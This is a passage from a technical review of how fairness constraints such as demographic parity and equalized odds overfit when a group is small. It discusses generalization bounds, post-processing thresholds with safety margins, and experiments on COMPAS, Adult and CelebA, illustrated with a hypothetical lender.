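VC dimension describes everything a family of classifiers could fit, including patterns that a particular algorithm would never find. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, instead use the mutual information between the training data and the trained classifier. This measures how much the classifier reveals about its data, and it is zero if the data had no influence. They combine it with a limit on how much the sample gap can change when one person's record changes:

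- demographic parity: 1/(people in A + 2) + 1/(people in B + 2)
- equalized odds: 2/(people in the smallest cell + 2)

The added twos prevent division by zero. For the lender, the limits are 1/1,002 + 1/62, or 0.017, and 2/14, or 0.143.

The demographic parity bound uses only the sizes of the two groups and the information that the classifier reveals about people's features and group membership. The equalized odds bound divides each group into cells by outcome, and its information term also includes outcomes, so that term is at least as large as the one for demographic parity.

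The second limit is about eight times the first, but part of that difference comes from the proof. Changing one record affects at most two cells. If the equalized odds limit added the terms for the two smallest cells, as the demographic parity limit adds the terms for the two groups, it would be 1/14 + 1/50, or 0.091. That is about five times the demographic parity limit, and group B's 60 members are also five times its 12 repayers.

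If the lender uses its data only to choose between two candidates, the choice reveals at most one bit of information about the data. In the version of the theorem that treats the whole sample at once, average overfitting is at most about 0.33 for demographic parity and 2.7 for equalized odds. Laakom and colleagues add the true and false positive gaps together, so their equalized odds measure cannot exceed 2, and the bound of 2.7 is uninformative. They also derive tighter bounds from the classifier's measured gaps and compute them in experiments on COMPAS and Adult.

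Laakom and colleagues define the "population" figure in these theorems as the average gap in new samples of the same size, not the gap between two population rates, so it includes the upward bias of small samples. The added twos distort it further. If the lender's fair classifier approved 150 of 200 repayers in group A and 9 of 12 in group B, both 75%, this definition would give true positive rates of 150/202 and 9/14, a gap of 0.10.

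Both distortions also affect the training gap, and they cancel on average for a classifier chosen without looking at the data. The difference therefore isolates the effect of training. But Laakom and colleagues point out that a small difference does not mean a classifier is fair, because its gap could be equally large on the training data and on new people.

### Recent bounds

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a probability distribution over classifiers instead of to a single one. The developer chooses a starting distribution before seeing the data, and training shifts it towards classifiers that perform well. The bound charges for the size of this shift, KL, so a flexible family costs little if training barely moves within it. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, extend a 2020 result by Oneto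 and colleagues to several fairness criteria. The population gap is at most the sample gap plus one margin for each group:

√((KL + ln(4√m/δ))/(2m))

At 95% confidence, the lender's two margins add up to 0.29 for the selection rate and 0.62 for the true positive rate, even if training causes no shift. With a KL divergence of 5, the totals rise to 0.39 and 0.84.

Bastian and colleagues then derive a tighter version and extend it to weighted-vote classifiers, which always give the same person the same decision. They also train classifiers by directly minimizing the bounds on error and unfairness. This accounts for the small group's wide margin during training, not just afterwards.

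Their definition of equalized odds, however, is less strict than one that takes the larger of the true and false positive gaps. They average the two gaps, weighting each by how common its outcome is. With a base rate of 20%, a true positive gap of 0.25 adds only 0.05 to the total. Under this definition, the lender's margin for equalized odds is about 0.40, not much more than the 0.29 for demographic parity. The rarer outcome, which is usually harder to measure, gets less weight.

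Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, bound the average difference between the sample gap and the population gap for demographic parity by

(1/p_A + 1/p_B) × √((κ + ln 2)/(2n))

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population and κ limits how much the classifier reveals about people's features and groups. (They calculate the sample gap using the true group shares, which avoids a further source of error.) For the lender the bound is 0.34 when κ is zero. If the same argument used the shares of the two repayer cells to cover equal opportunity, the bound would be about 1.7, more than the largest possible gap.

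Their main addition concerns developers who reuse the same data many times. A developer might check the gap after each round of training, adjust a setting and keep the version that looks best. Zamani and colleagues prove that the information revealed at each step adds up, and that the total applies to whichever version the developer keeps. After ten yes-or-no choices based on the data, the lender's bound for demographic parity exceeds 1. Publishing results by group along the way also adds to the total if later decisions depend on them.

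Zamani and colleagues also show why limiting what a classifier reveals about group membership isn't enough. The classifier can still memorize the other features of its training sample, so a small gap on that sample may not carry over to new people.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the difference between the criteria

An upper bound can be larger for equalized odds because the criterion is harder to satisfy or because the proof is looser. Some of these bounds are clearly loose. For a classifier fixed in advance, Zamani and colleagues bound the average error by 0.34, but the actual average is about 0.05. Their bound also doubles when a group's share of the population halves, although the sampling noise grows by only about 40%. They state that a large bound is inconclusive for any particular learner.

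Very accurate classifiers can have true positive rates that are less noisy than their selection rates, but they are less of an exception once a search chooses among them. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 41%, and every classifier in one family makes only 1% errors in both groups, so the selection rates differ by about 0.09. In a sample of 60 people from group B, a single classifier from this family meets a tolerance of 0.05 about 30% of the time, mainly when the sample happens to include extra repayers. Suppose a second family has the same gap of 0.09 in true positive rates, which are 0.99 and 0.90. With 25 repayers in group B, a single classifier from this family meets the tolerance slightly less often, 27% of the time.

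With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 47% in the first family and over 99% in the second. Accurate classifiers approve nearly the same people, so an unusual mix of outcomes affects them all in the same way, and searching among them adds little to the chance of finding one that passes. When each classifier misses a different tenth of the repayers, the search has 20 separate chances to find one that passes. A criterion can therefore be easier to overfit even when it is easier to measure for a fixed classifier.

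Lower bounds are better evidence of difficulty because they show what a method cannot avoid. Woodworth and colleagues' example gives the most direct comparison of the two criteria, since the demographic parity version differs only in using the group in place of the cell. It shows that constrained training can hide a larger gap when fewer people count towards a rate, but not that this happens in every dataset. The example does not apply after the second-stage correction.

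Two other lower bounds concern accuracy. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, study the smallest error that any method can guarantee under demographic parity. The most accurate fair classifier uses a different threshold for each group, and the lender has to estimate these thresholds from its sample. In part of their proof, they construct two populations that need different thresholds but are too similar for a sample to distinguish reliably, so any method will be wrong for at least one of them.

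The constraint can worsen the overall rate only when the tolerance is strict enough to change the thresholds. Even then, the loss may be smaller than the error from estimating each applicant's chance of repaying, in which case the overall rate does not get worse.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, prove a lower bound on the extra error of any method that keeps the population gap in equal opportunity within the tolerance with a chosen probability, whatever the population and sample size. Such methods unavoidably lose accuracy, and they lose more if the classifier cannot use group membership when it makes decisions. Under a very strict tolerance, the extra error of such a classifier may approach a constant, which would leave it with little predictive value.

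The two papers establish that finite samples can reduce accuracy under demographic parity and under equal opportunity, but we can't tell from their rates which criterion reduces it more. Hou and Zhang point out that Zeng and colleagues' measure of excess error is always smaller than their own. Zeng and colleagues' method also meets the tolerance only as the sample grows, whereas Hou and Zhang require it at every sample size. A greater loss of accuracy in Hou and Zhang's paper could therefore come from their stricter guarantee.

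## Adjusting decisions after training when a group is small

With post-processing, a lender can change the gaps between groups without retraining its model. The lender adjusts only how the model's scores or decisions turn into approvals in each group, as in the second step of Woodworth and colleagues' procedure. This correction has little room to overfit, but the lender still has to estimate it from its sample.

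### One threshold per group for demographic parity

Suppose the model gives each applicant a score, with higher scores for people more likely to repay. To satisfy demographic parity, the lender picks a target selection rate, such as 23%, and approves that share of each group, starting with the highest scores. This means approving the top 230 applicants in group A and the top 14 in group B. Each threshold is a quantile of one group's scores, so the lender can set it without knowing who repaid, although it needs some repayment outcomes to train the model and choose a good target rate.

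Zeng and colleagues describe the most accurate classifier for a given tolerance. With no constraint, it approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. If that leaves too large a gap, the two thresholds move in opposite directions:

- group with the higher selection rate: 1/2 + t/(2 × group's share of the population)
- other group: 1/2 − t/(2 × group's share of the population)

Here t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the tolerance. Because the formula divides by the group's share, the smaller group's threshold moves much further. If the lender lowers group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.33, group A's rises only to 0.51. The most accurate correction therefore mostly changes the threshold that the lender can estimate least precisely.

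Demographic parity can require some randomness when scores are tied, but only among applicants with the same score. If six of group B's 60 applicants share the score at the threshold, approving all six raises the group's selection rate by 0.10 at once. Zeng and colleagues' method can instead approve a random fraction of them.

### Two rates and one threshold

A threshold sets both a group's true positive rate and its false positive rate. As the lender lowers the threshold, both rates rise from 0, when the lender approves nobody, to 1, when it approves everyone. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve of achievable pairs. The curves differ between groups if the scores predict repayment better in one group. In the following invented example, the scores predict repayment better in group A.

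| Threshold | Group A, false positive rate | Group A, true positive rate | Group B, false positive rate | Group B, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The lender can easily achieve equal opportunity by using the medium threshold in group A and the low one in group B, which makes both true positive rates 0.75. But the false positive rates are 0.10 in group A and 0.35 in group B. Using the medium threshold in both groups equalizes the false positive rates but not the true positive rates. Equalized odds requires a pair of true and false positive rates that lies on both groups' ROC curves, and the curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everyone.

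Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing. If the lender flips a coin to decide which of two rules to apply to an applicant, its rates fall halfway between those of the two rules. Other probabilities give the other points on the line between them. Mixing rules therefore lets the lender reach points under each group's curve as well as on it. The areas under the two groups' curves overlap, and the lender picks the point in the overlap with the lowest error.

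The same idea works for a classifier that gives decisions but no scores. In each group, the achievable pairs fill a four-sided region whose corners correspond to following the classifier, reversing its every decision, approving everyone and approving nobody. Any correction is defined by the same four approval probabilities as in Woodworth and colleagues' second step. Hardt and colleagues show that finding the best four is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

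Suppose the lender uses the medium threshold in both groups. The best correction leaves group B's true positive rate at 0.50 and lowers group A's to match. To do this, the lender approves a random 65% of the group A applicants whom the classifier approved and a random 4% of those it rejected. Group A's false positive rate stays at 0.10. The overall error rate rises from 13.3% to 18.0%, not far below the 20% it would be if the lender rejected everyone.

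Group B's applicants get the same decisions as before, so the correction reaches equality only by rejecting more group A applicants who would repay. Hardt and colleagues argue that this makes the decision maker bear the losses from poor predictions, which gives it a reason to collect better features and data for the group it predicts badly. That incentive is least useful when the group is small, because there are few people to collect data from.

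### Setting group B's threshold from twelve repayers

Hardt and colleagues' correction assumes that the lender knows the population rates, but the lender can only estimate them from its sample. Suppose the original classifier, whose true positive rate is 0.75 in both groups, approves 7 of the 12 repayers in group B's sample. Ignoring noise in the other rates, the lender would lower group A's true positive rate to 0.58 to match. Group B's rate among new applicants is still 0.75, so the correction creates a gap of 0.17 where there was none. If the classifier had approved 11 of the 12, the correction would have lowered group B's rate to about 0.62, creating a gap of 0.13 in the other direction.

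The correction is still worthwhile when the true gap is large compared with the noise. If group B's true rate were 0.50, correcting on samples of this size would reduce the gap from 0.25 to about 0.12 on average.

Choosing a threshold on scores has the same problem. To aim for a true positive rate of 0.75, the lender could set group B's threshold at the ninth-highest score among its 12 repayers. The share of all group B repayers who score above that threshold varies from sample to sample and, if no scores are tied, follows a Beta(9, 4) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. For the selection rate, the lender sets the threshold at the 14th-highest of 60 scores, and the share above it follows a Beta(14, 47) distribution.

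| | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Average rate in the population | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Range in 95% of samples | 0.13 to 0.34 | 0.43 to 0.90 |
| Chance of being within 0.05 of the target | 65% | 30% |
| Chance of being within 0.10 of the target | 94% | 56% |

Applicants with unknown outcomes would narrow the first range directly, but they can help with the second only through an outcome model.

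### Safety margins

If a lender adjusts its thresholds until the sample gap exactly equals the tolerance, the population gap will exceed the tolerance about half the time. A method that seeks accuracy tends to stop at this point, because reducing the gap further usually lowers accuracy. More data makes the violations smaller but not less frequent. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that when the constraint is binding, the chance of a violation approaches one half as the sample grows.

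To do better, the lender has to keep the sample gap below the tolerance by a safety margin. For a 95% chance of success, that margin is about 1.64 times the standard error of the gap. The next table applies this to the lender's classifier with a tolerance of 0.15.

| Gap | Standard error | Safety margin | Largest sample gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.056 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| False positive rate | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
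| True positive rate | 0.129 | 0.21 | none |

For the true positive rate, the margin is larger than the tolerance, so even a classifier with a sample gap of zero does not qualify if its true positive rate is near 0.75. The smallest tolerance such a classifier could meet with 95% confidence is about 0.25, compared with 0.11 for selection rates. A classifier that approves nobody would still qualify, because its true positive rate would be zero in both groups.

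### Choosing thresholds by rank

The normal approximation behind these margins is rough for 12 people. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2023) avoids it by using ranks. The method takes any trained model and a labelled sample, scores everyone, and sorts the scores within each cell. For equal opportunity, each candidate classifier uses the score of one repayer in group A and one in group B as its two thresholds. The Beta distributions then give an upper bound on the probability that the population gap exceeds the tolerance. The method discards every candidate whose bound is above the chosen failure probability and returns the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated error.

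In a small cell, it may have to discard them all. A valid candidate is sure to exist if the number of people in each relevant group or cell is at least

- demographic parity and equal opportunity: ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − α)
- equalized odds: ln(δ/4)/ln(1 − α)

where α is the tolerance and δ the failure probability. For δ = 0.05, this gives the following sizes.

| Criterion | People who count | Minimum at a tolerance of 0.10 | Size of group B at a 20% base rate | Smallest tolerance for the lender |
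|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone in the group | 36 | 36 | 0.06 |
| Equal opportunity | People with positive outcomes | 36 | 180 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds | Each cell separately | 42 | 210 | 0.31 |

Equal opportunity can require a much larger sample than demographic parity, not just a slightly larger one as Li and colleagues describe. The formula gives the same number for both, but for equal opportunity only people with positive outcomes count toward it. At a base rate of 5%, a group would need 720 members for equal opportunity and 36 for demographic parity.

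The formula slightly overstates the tolerance the lender needs, because it allows for both groups being small. With 200 repayers in group A, the method would have a valid candidate for equal opportunity at a tolerance of about 0.22.

A valid candidate may still not be useful. At the minimum size, the candidate that is sure to qualify sets each group's threshold at its highest-scoring repayer. It approves almost nobody, so the gap is small only because both true positive rates are close to zero. For a classifier that approves about 75% of repayers, with a tolerance of 0.10, the normal approximation suggests that group B would need about 110 repayers, three times the minimum of 36.

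Li and colleagues tested FaiREE on simulated data and on Adult. Their first simulation used 1,000 people, with about 120 in the smallest cell. They compared FaiREE with FairBayes, an earlier method that estimates the most accurate fair thresholds but has no finite-sample guarantee, and with Hardt and colleagues' randomized correction, which aims for a gap of zero. In the selected results below, the 95th percentile is the gap that one run in twenty exceeded.

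| Data and method | Tolerance | Average true positive gap | 95th percentile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, FairBayes | 0.08 | 0.117 | 0.265 | 66.3% |
| Simulation, FaiREE for equal opportunity | 0.08 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 62.1% |
| Simulation, FaiREE for equalized odds | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.079 | 55.2% |
| Simulation, randomized correction | zero | 0.061 | 0.146 | 47.2% |
| Adult, FairBayes | 0.07 | 0.107 | 0.140 | 84.7% |
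| Adult, FaiREE for equal opportunity | 0.07 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 84.5% |
| Adult, FaiREE for equalized odds | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 51.2% |
| Adult, FaiREE for equalized odds | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 84.5% |
| Adult, randomized correction | zero | 0.043 | 0.112 | 81.5% |

FaiREE kept the 95th percentile under the tolerance in all of these tests, but FairBayes did not. In a second simulation, FairBayes's 95th percentile was 0.68 at a tolerance of 0.08.

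The accuracy figures are less encouraging when compared with predicting the same outcome for everyone. In the first simulation, 61% of people had the more common outcome, so predicting it for everyone would be right 61% of the time and would satisfy equalized odds perfectly. At a tolerance of 0.08, FaiREE for equal opportunity beat this by about one percentage point, while the equalized odds version and the randomized correction did worse.

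On the Adult dataset, the equalized odds version of FaiREE was only 51.2% accurate at a tolerance of 0.07, while predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate. Adult is large, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason. FaiREE uses one threshold per group and does not randomize, and probably no accurate pair of thresholds brought both gaps within 0.07. At a tolerance of 0.10, such a pair evidently existed, and accuracy returned to 84.5%.

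### A guarantee for any population

Hou and Zhang also designed a method to keep the population gap at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ for any population, which is the same requirement their lower bound assumes.

Their method first uses one part of the data to estimate each person's chance of a positive outcome. On the other part, it starts from the most accurate thresholds and shifts them in the direction that reduces the gap. A single number controls the shift, and the method stops at the smallest value that brings the sample gap down to α minus a safety margin. Because the search covers only one number, the margin does not grow with the complexity of the original model. For each group, the proof adds

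72 × √(2·ln(4e²)/m) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2m))

to the margin. For demographic parity, m is the number of people in the group. For equal opportunity, it is the number with positive outcomes, and for equal false positive rates, the number with negative outcomes. Hou and Zhang treat equalized odds separately, because it can't be written as a single difference between rates.

The constants make this margin too large to use in practice. At δ = 0.05, it is 30 for the lender's selection rates and 68 for its true positive rates, but no gap can exceed 1. The theorem also requires a tolerance of at least twice the margin, so a tolerance of 0.10 would require about 57 million people with positive outcomes in each group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest margin. The ratio between the lender's two margins is again √5 and does not depend on the constants.

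In their experiments, they replaced the margin with √(ln(1/δ)/m), where m appears to count everyone with a positive outcome in both groups. For the lender, m would be 212 and the margin 0.12, well below the 0.21 needed based on the standard error. With a tolerance of 0.15, a classifier that just passed would exceed the tolerance in the population about a quarter of the time instead of one time in twenty. The margin for a small group therefore has to depend on that group's own cell.

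The shorter margin worked fairly well in a simulation that used 1,000 people to set the thresholds, about 120 of them in the smaller positive cell. Over 100 runs with classifiers that could use group membership, the 95th percentile of the gap in true positive rates was 0.078 at a tolerance of 0.08 and 0.179 at a tolerance of 0.17. The fair plug-in rule, which has no margin, reached 0.252 and 0.295 at the same tolerances.

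On Adult, with 16,000 people for setting the thresholds, the 95th percentiles were above the tolerance every time.

| Tolerance | Hou and Zhang's method, 95th percentile | Fair plug-in rule, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.060 | 0.115 |
| 0.06 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| 0.10 | 0.124 | 0.135 |

Hou and Zhang call this approximate control. Part of the excess comes from sampling noise in the test set used to measure the gaps, so the population gaps may have stayed within the tolerance more often than the measured gaps did. The average gaps, from 0.027 to 0.069, were all below the tolerance.

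### Setting the margin during training

A developer can also build the margin into training. Xue and colleagues require the constraint to hold on the training data and on every slightly reweighted version of it. How much reweighting they allow depends on the probability of success that the user asks for. In large samples, this is equivalent to adding a multiple of the constraint's standard error, so the margin is wider for classifiers whose gap is noisier.

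They tested the method on the Adult dataset with logistic regression, treating the full dataset as the population and drawing 100 training samples, each half its size. They set tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05 on the selection-rate gap between men and women. Plain training, with no margin, met demographic parity about half the time. The calibrated method met it about as often as requested, for requested rates of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. At the 95% setting, the error rate was about two percentage points higher than with plain training.

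The pattern was similar for equal false positive rates, but success rates varied more between tolerances. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance of outcomes and genders in Adult. Some variation would occur anyway, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points over 100 runs. The test was also mild for equalized odds, because about three-quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so the false positive rate is computed from the larger income group within each gender. Xue and colleagues also compared true positive rates for credit card customers with and without graduate degrees, and again reached the requested success rates.

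Equalized odds requires a classifier to meet two such constraints at once. The true and false positive rates are measured on different people, so their errors are nearly independent. If both constraints are binding, plain training would satisfy both only about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of meeting both, the lender would need about a 97.5% chance of meeting each, which raises the margin for its true positive gap from 0.21 to 0.25.

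The theory behind the calibrated method assumes large samples, and one simplification matters in small cells. To simplify the true positive rate, Xue and colleagues estimate the share of people in each cell and then treat it as fixed. This overstates the noise when the true positive rate is high, because it counts random variation in the number of repayers as if it affected the rate directly. The lender's margin would then be 0.42, twice what it should be. Writing the same constraint in terms of the false negative rate, which is 0.25, would reduce the margin to 0.24.

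### What the correction costs in accuracy

Some loss of accuracy would remain even with unlimited data, because fair thresholds usually differ from the most accurate ones. Zeng and colleagues measured the total loss for demographic parity on the Adult dataset over 1,000 repetitions. As the tolerance fell from 0.14 to zero, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.1%. The average gap was below the tolerance at every setting except zero, where it was 0.008. But their method has no explicit safety margin. At a tolerance of 0.10, the average gap was 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.003, which suggests that roughly one run in ten exceeded the tolerance.

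The lender pays a further price for estimating thresholds from a finite sample. When the tolerance is strict enough to change the thresholds, Zeng and colleagues' worst-case lower bound on the excess error is proportional to

n^(−(γ + 1)β/(2β + d)) + n^(−(γ + 1)/(2γ))

Here n is the sample size, d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the chance of repayment varies with them, and γ is larger when fewer people are close to the thresholds. The first term comes from estimating each person's chance of repayment, and the second from estimating the thresholds.

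The second term is larger only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). With 11 features and β = 1, γ would have to exceed 6.5, which means that hardly anyone is near a threshold. Most people are then easy to classify, but the thresholds are hard to locate because moving them barely changes the selection rates.

For equal opportunity, Hou and Zhang's upper bound on the extra error includes a similar term for the fairness correction, proportional to

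λ × √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where λ measures how far the constraint shifts the classifier. If the classifier may use group membership, λ is at most 1. Their lower bound for such classifiers has no matching term and shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary classification. They conjecture that the term is unavoidable, but have not proved it. They also assume that each group's positive cell makes up at least a fixed share of the population. The rates therefore describe what happens as the whole sample grows, not how the price rises as one cell gets smaller.

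The proven penalty is higher when the classifier may not use group membership. Hou and Zhang give the example of US college admissions, where the Supreme Court has banned the use of race. A lender under such a rule can't set a separate threshold for group B. It has to infer from the other features who is likely to belong to the group and lower the threshold for those people, so errors in guessing the group add to the error in its decisions. If the features predict group membership poorly, the lender has to shift its decisions a lot to close a small gap. In some populations λ grows in proportion to 1/α, so halving the tolerance α doubles λ.

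Hou and Zhang's simulation shows the difference. The table compares the error rates of their trained classifiers with those of the best possible fair classifiers, which they could calculate because they had designed the simulated population.

| | Error at a tolerance of 0.20 | Error at a tolerance of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| May use group membership, trained | 17.0% | 18.3% |
| May use group membership, best possible | 15.5% | 16.1% |
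| May not use it, trained | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| May not use it, best possible | 21.7% | 26.3% |

With the tighter tolerance, the trained classifiers lost 1.3 points when they could use group membership and 5.9 points when they could not. Most of the 5.9-point loss would remain with unlimited data, since the best possible classifier lost 4.6 points.

On the Adult dataset, the error rate was about 15% with or without access to gender, and it barely changed as the tolerance fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The minimax results describe worst-case populations, and Adult is evidently not one of them for equal opportunity.

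## Measured differences between imposed and observed fairness

Suppose the lender trains a classifier with a tolerance of 0.05 on the gap in true positive rates. A year later, it measures a gap of 0.25 on new applicants. The increase has four possible causes, and in this invented example all four contribute.

| Quantity | True positive gap | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.05 | |
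| Gap on the training data | 0.08 | The optimizer never met the constraint |
| Gap in the population that the training data came from | 0.15 | Fairness overfitting |
| Gap in the population of new applicants | 0.18 | The population changed |
| Gap in the sample of new applicants | 0.25 | Sampling noise |

The lender sees only the tolerance, the training gap and the final figure. It can tell that the optimizer missed the tolerance by 0.03, but not how much each remaining cause contributed to the other 0.17.

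To isolate overfitting, researchers split one dataset at random many times, train on one part and measure the gap on both parts. Random splitting rules out a changed population as the cause, and averaging over many splits removes most of the noise. If the two parts are the same size, the upward bias in measured gaps is also about the same in both. To detect a changed population, researchers compare people held out from the original data with people who arrived later, and check whether the difference exceeds its standard error. With 12 repayers in group B, the standard error is too large for the lender to detect a change of 0.03.

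### Overfitting on COMPAS and Adult

Laakom and colleagues used this kind of design alongside their theorems. For each training size n, they drew 21 random sets of 2n people and split each in half 50 times, for 1,050 runs. In each run, they trained a neural network on one half and tested it on the other. They used training sets of 250 to 2,500 people from COMPAS or 7,500 to 20,000 from Adult, and defined the groups by gender or race.

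The study compared ordinary training with five methods that add a penalty for unfairness. Three aim at demographic parity. DiffDP penalizes the difference between the groups' average predictions, while HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalize broader measures of dependence between predictions and group membership. DiffOdd aims at equalized odds and DiffEopp at equal opportunity, both by penalizing differences between groups among people with the same actual outcome.

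On the COMPAS dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, ordinary training and three of the penalized methods overfitted, especially on small training sets. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the training and test fairness gaps, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it. A penalty can therefore make the training gap a less reliable estimate of the gap on new people.

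Laakom and colleagues show the sizes of these differences in graphs, but their table of test gaps gives upper limits on some of them. A training gap can't be negative, so average overfitting can't exceed the average test gap. For DiffDP with gender, the test gap was 0.056 with 250 training examples and 0.026 with 2,500, so average overfitting was no larger than those values.

The experiments do not show that the equalized odds methods did worse. Equalized odds is measured as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so it isn't on the same scale as the selection-rate gap. If each group is split evenly between the two outcomes, the sum for a fair classifier averages about 2.8 times the selection-rate gap, and a factor of two comes from adding the two gaps. The equalized odds methods were also tested only on COMPAS.

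The cells in these experiments were small enough for the question to matter. In the version of COMPAS that Bastian and colleagues describe, 20% of defendants are women, and 36% of those women reoffended within two years. If the same shares apply here, a training set of 250 would include about 50 women, about 18 of whom reoffended. DiffDP would compare the average prediction for the 50 women with the average for the 200 men, while DiffOdd would also depend on the average for the 18 women who reoffended.

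### Balanced batches

Neural networks usually train on small batches. A random batch of 32 people from COMPAS would include about six women, so the gap in selection rates between men and women in any one batch is very noisy. Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of each batch from each group. The average selection-rate gaps on COMPAS test data, with groups defined by gender, were as follows.

| Method | 250 examples, ordinary batches | 250 examples, balanced | 2,500 examples, ordinary batches | 2,500 examples, balanced |
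|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing reduced the test gap for every method at every training size on both Adult and COMPAS. The reductions varied widely, and few came close to the "order of magnitude" that the paper's captions describe. On Adult with 20,000 examples, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.086 to 0.018 with HSIC, but only from 0.084 to 0.063 with DiffDP.

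Balancing seems to have worked mainly by helping the optimizer reach a fair classifier. Laakom and colleagues instead present it as a remedy for overfitting, because their bound is tighter when the groups are equal in size. But overfitting and sampling noise both shrink as the training and test sets grow, and without balancing, HSIC's gap stayed near 0.10 at every size from 250 to 2,500 examples. Most of that gap was probably there in training too, because the penalty was too weak or the optimizer handled it badly. Balancing also helped DiffDP and HSIC most at 2,500 examples, where there should be the least overfitting to remove.

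DiffDP's final gap of 0.003 is suspiciously small. On a test set of 500 women and 2,000 men, a perfectly fair classifier that selects half of all defendants would have an average gap of about 0.02 by chance alone. An average of 0.003 is possible only if the model predicts nearly the same thing for everyone. Such a model satisfies both criteria but is of little use, so some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less informative.

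These tests covered demographic parity only. Balancing for equalized odds would mean drawing a quarter of each batch from each combination of group and label. In Adult, women with high incomes make up about 3.6% of the data, so they would appear about seven times as often as in random batches. Balancing by gender alone raises women's share only from 33% to 50%. Training a network on the same few people so often could reduce the optimizer's error but increase overfitting.

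### Rare cells in a large dataset

A neural network can overfit a cell even when the whole dataset is large. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on making fairness carry over to new data, describes an image classifier whose equalized odds gap grew more than ten times as much from training to test data as its error rate did.

Part of the reason is that a classifier with no errors always satisfies equalized odds. A network flexible enough to classify all its training data correctly therefore satisfies equalized odds on that data without having learned to treat the groups alike. It can't satisfy demographic parity this way if base rates differ between groups.

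The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network predicted whether a person had blond hair, and the groups were women and men. The training data had 94,509 women and 68,261 men, but only 1,387 of the men were blond. The test data had 180 blond men. The paper combined ordinary training with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method that searches a grid of penalties, and did this separately for each criterion.

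| Tolerance | Equalized odds gap, training | Equalized odds gap, test | Demographic parity gap, training | Demographic parity gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.69% | 20.29% | 4.72% | 1.35% |
| 5% | 9.45% | 17.92% | 8.34% | 5.17% |
| 10% | 11.37% | 26.15% | 9.77% | 6.83% |

At the strictest tolerance, the equalized odds gap exceeded the tolerance by 5.7 percentage points on the training data because the optimizer failed to satisfy the constraint. The gap rose by a further 13.6 points on the test data, probably mostly because of overfitting. The standard error of a rate measured on 180 men is at most 3.7 points, so test noise is unlikely to account for a rise that large.

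The demographic parity gap was about three percentage points smaller on the test data than on the training data at every tolerance. This seems to be due to a difference in the populations. In the training data, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men were blond, a difference of 22.2 points. In the test data, the shares were 20.2% and 2.3%, a difference of 17.9 points. A classifier that detects blond hair reasonably well will therefore select a smaller share of women in the test data, which brings the two selection rates closer together. Without this difference in populations, the demographic parity gap would probably have been about the same on both sets.

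The change in population might also have affected the equalized odds gap, but models trained with the paper's own method had no such increase on the same photographs. A network gives each outcome a score and predicts the outcome with the higher score. During training, *FIFA*'s method subtracts a margin from the correct outcome's score, so that score has to exceed the other by more than the margin. The margin is larger for the rarer outcome, and it can be larger still for the smaller group within each outcome. In CelebA, blond men have the rarer outcome and are the smaller group within it. With a larger margin, a new photograph can differ more from the training photographs without changing the prediction. The method uses group membership only in training.

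With these margins, the test gap in equalized odds was between 2.7% and 3.3% at all three tolerances. An earlier method with margins for outcomes but not for groups had test gaps between 3.0% and 5.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the margins for outcomes, which emphasize the rarer outcome. At the 1% tolerance, the two methods differed by 2.6 percentage points, or about five of the 180 blond men.

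The reported figures come from the best models in each search, which for the smaller datasets meant those with the lowest combined error and unfairness on the test data. If the same rule applied to CelebA, all of its test figures are somewhat optimistic. The margins also add settings to tune, which gives the search more chances to find a model that does well on these test photographs.

The same problem did not appear on Adult, where the paper used logistic regression, which has far less capacity to memorize. The smallest cell was 1,179 high-income women, slightly fewer than the 1,387 blond men. At a tolerance of 1%, the equalized odds gap rose from 10.4% in training to 10.9% in testing, and the demographic parity gap rose from 3.3% to 3.7%. The equalized odds gap was far above the tolerance, but nearly all of the excess was already present in training. A cell of over a thousand people can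 therefore be large enough for logistic regression but too small for a neural network.

### Repeating the training

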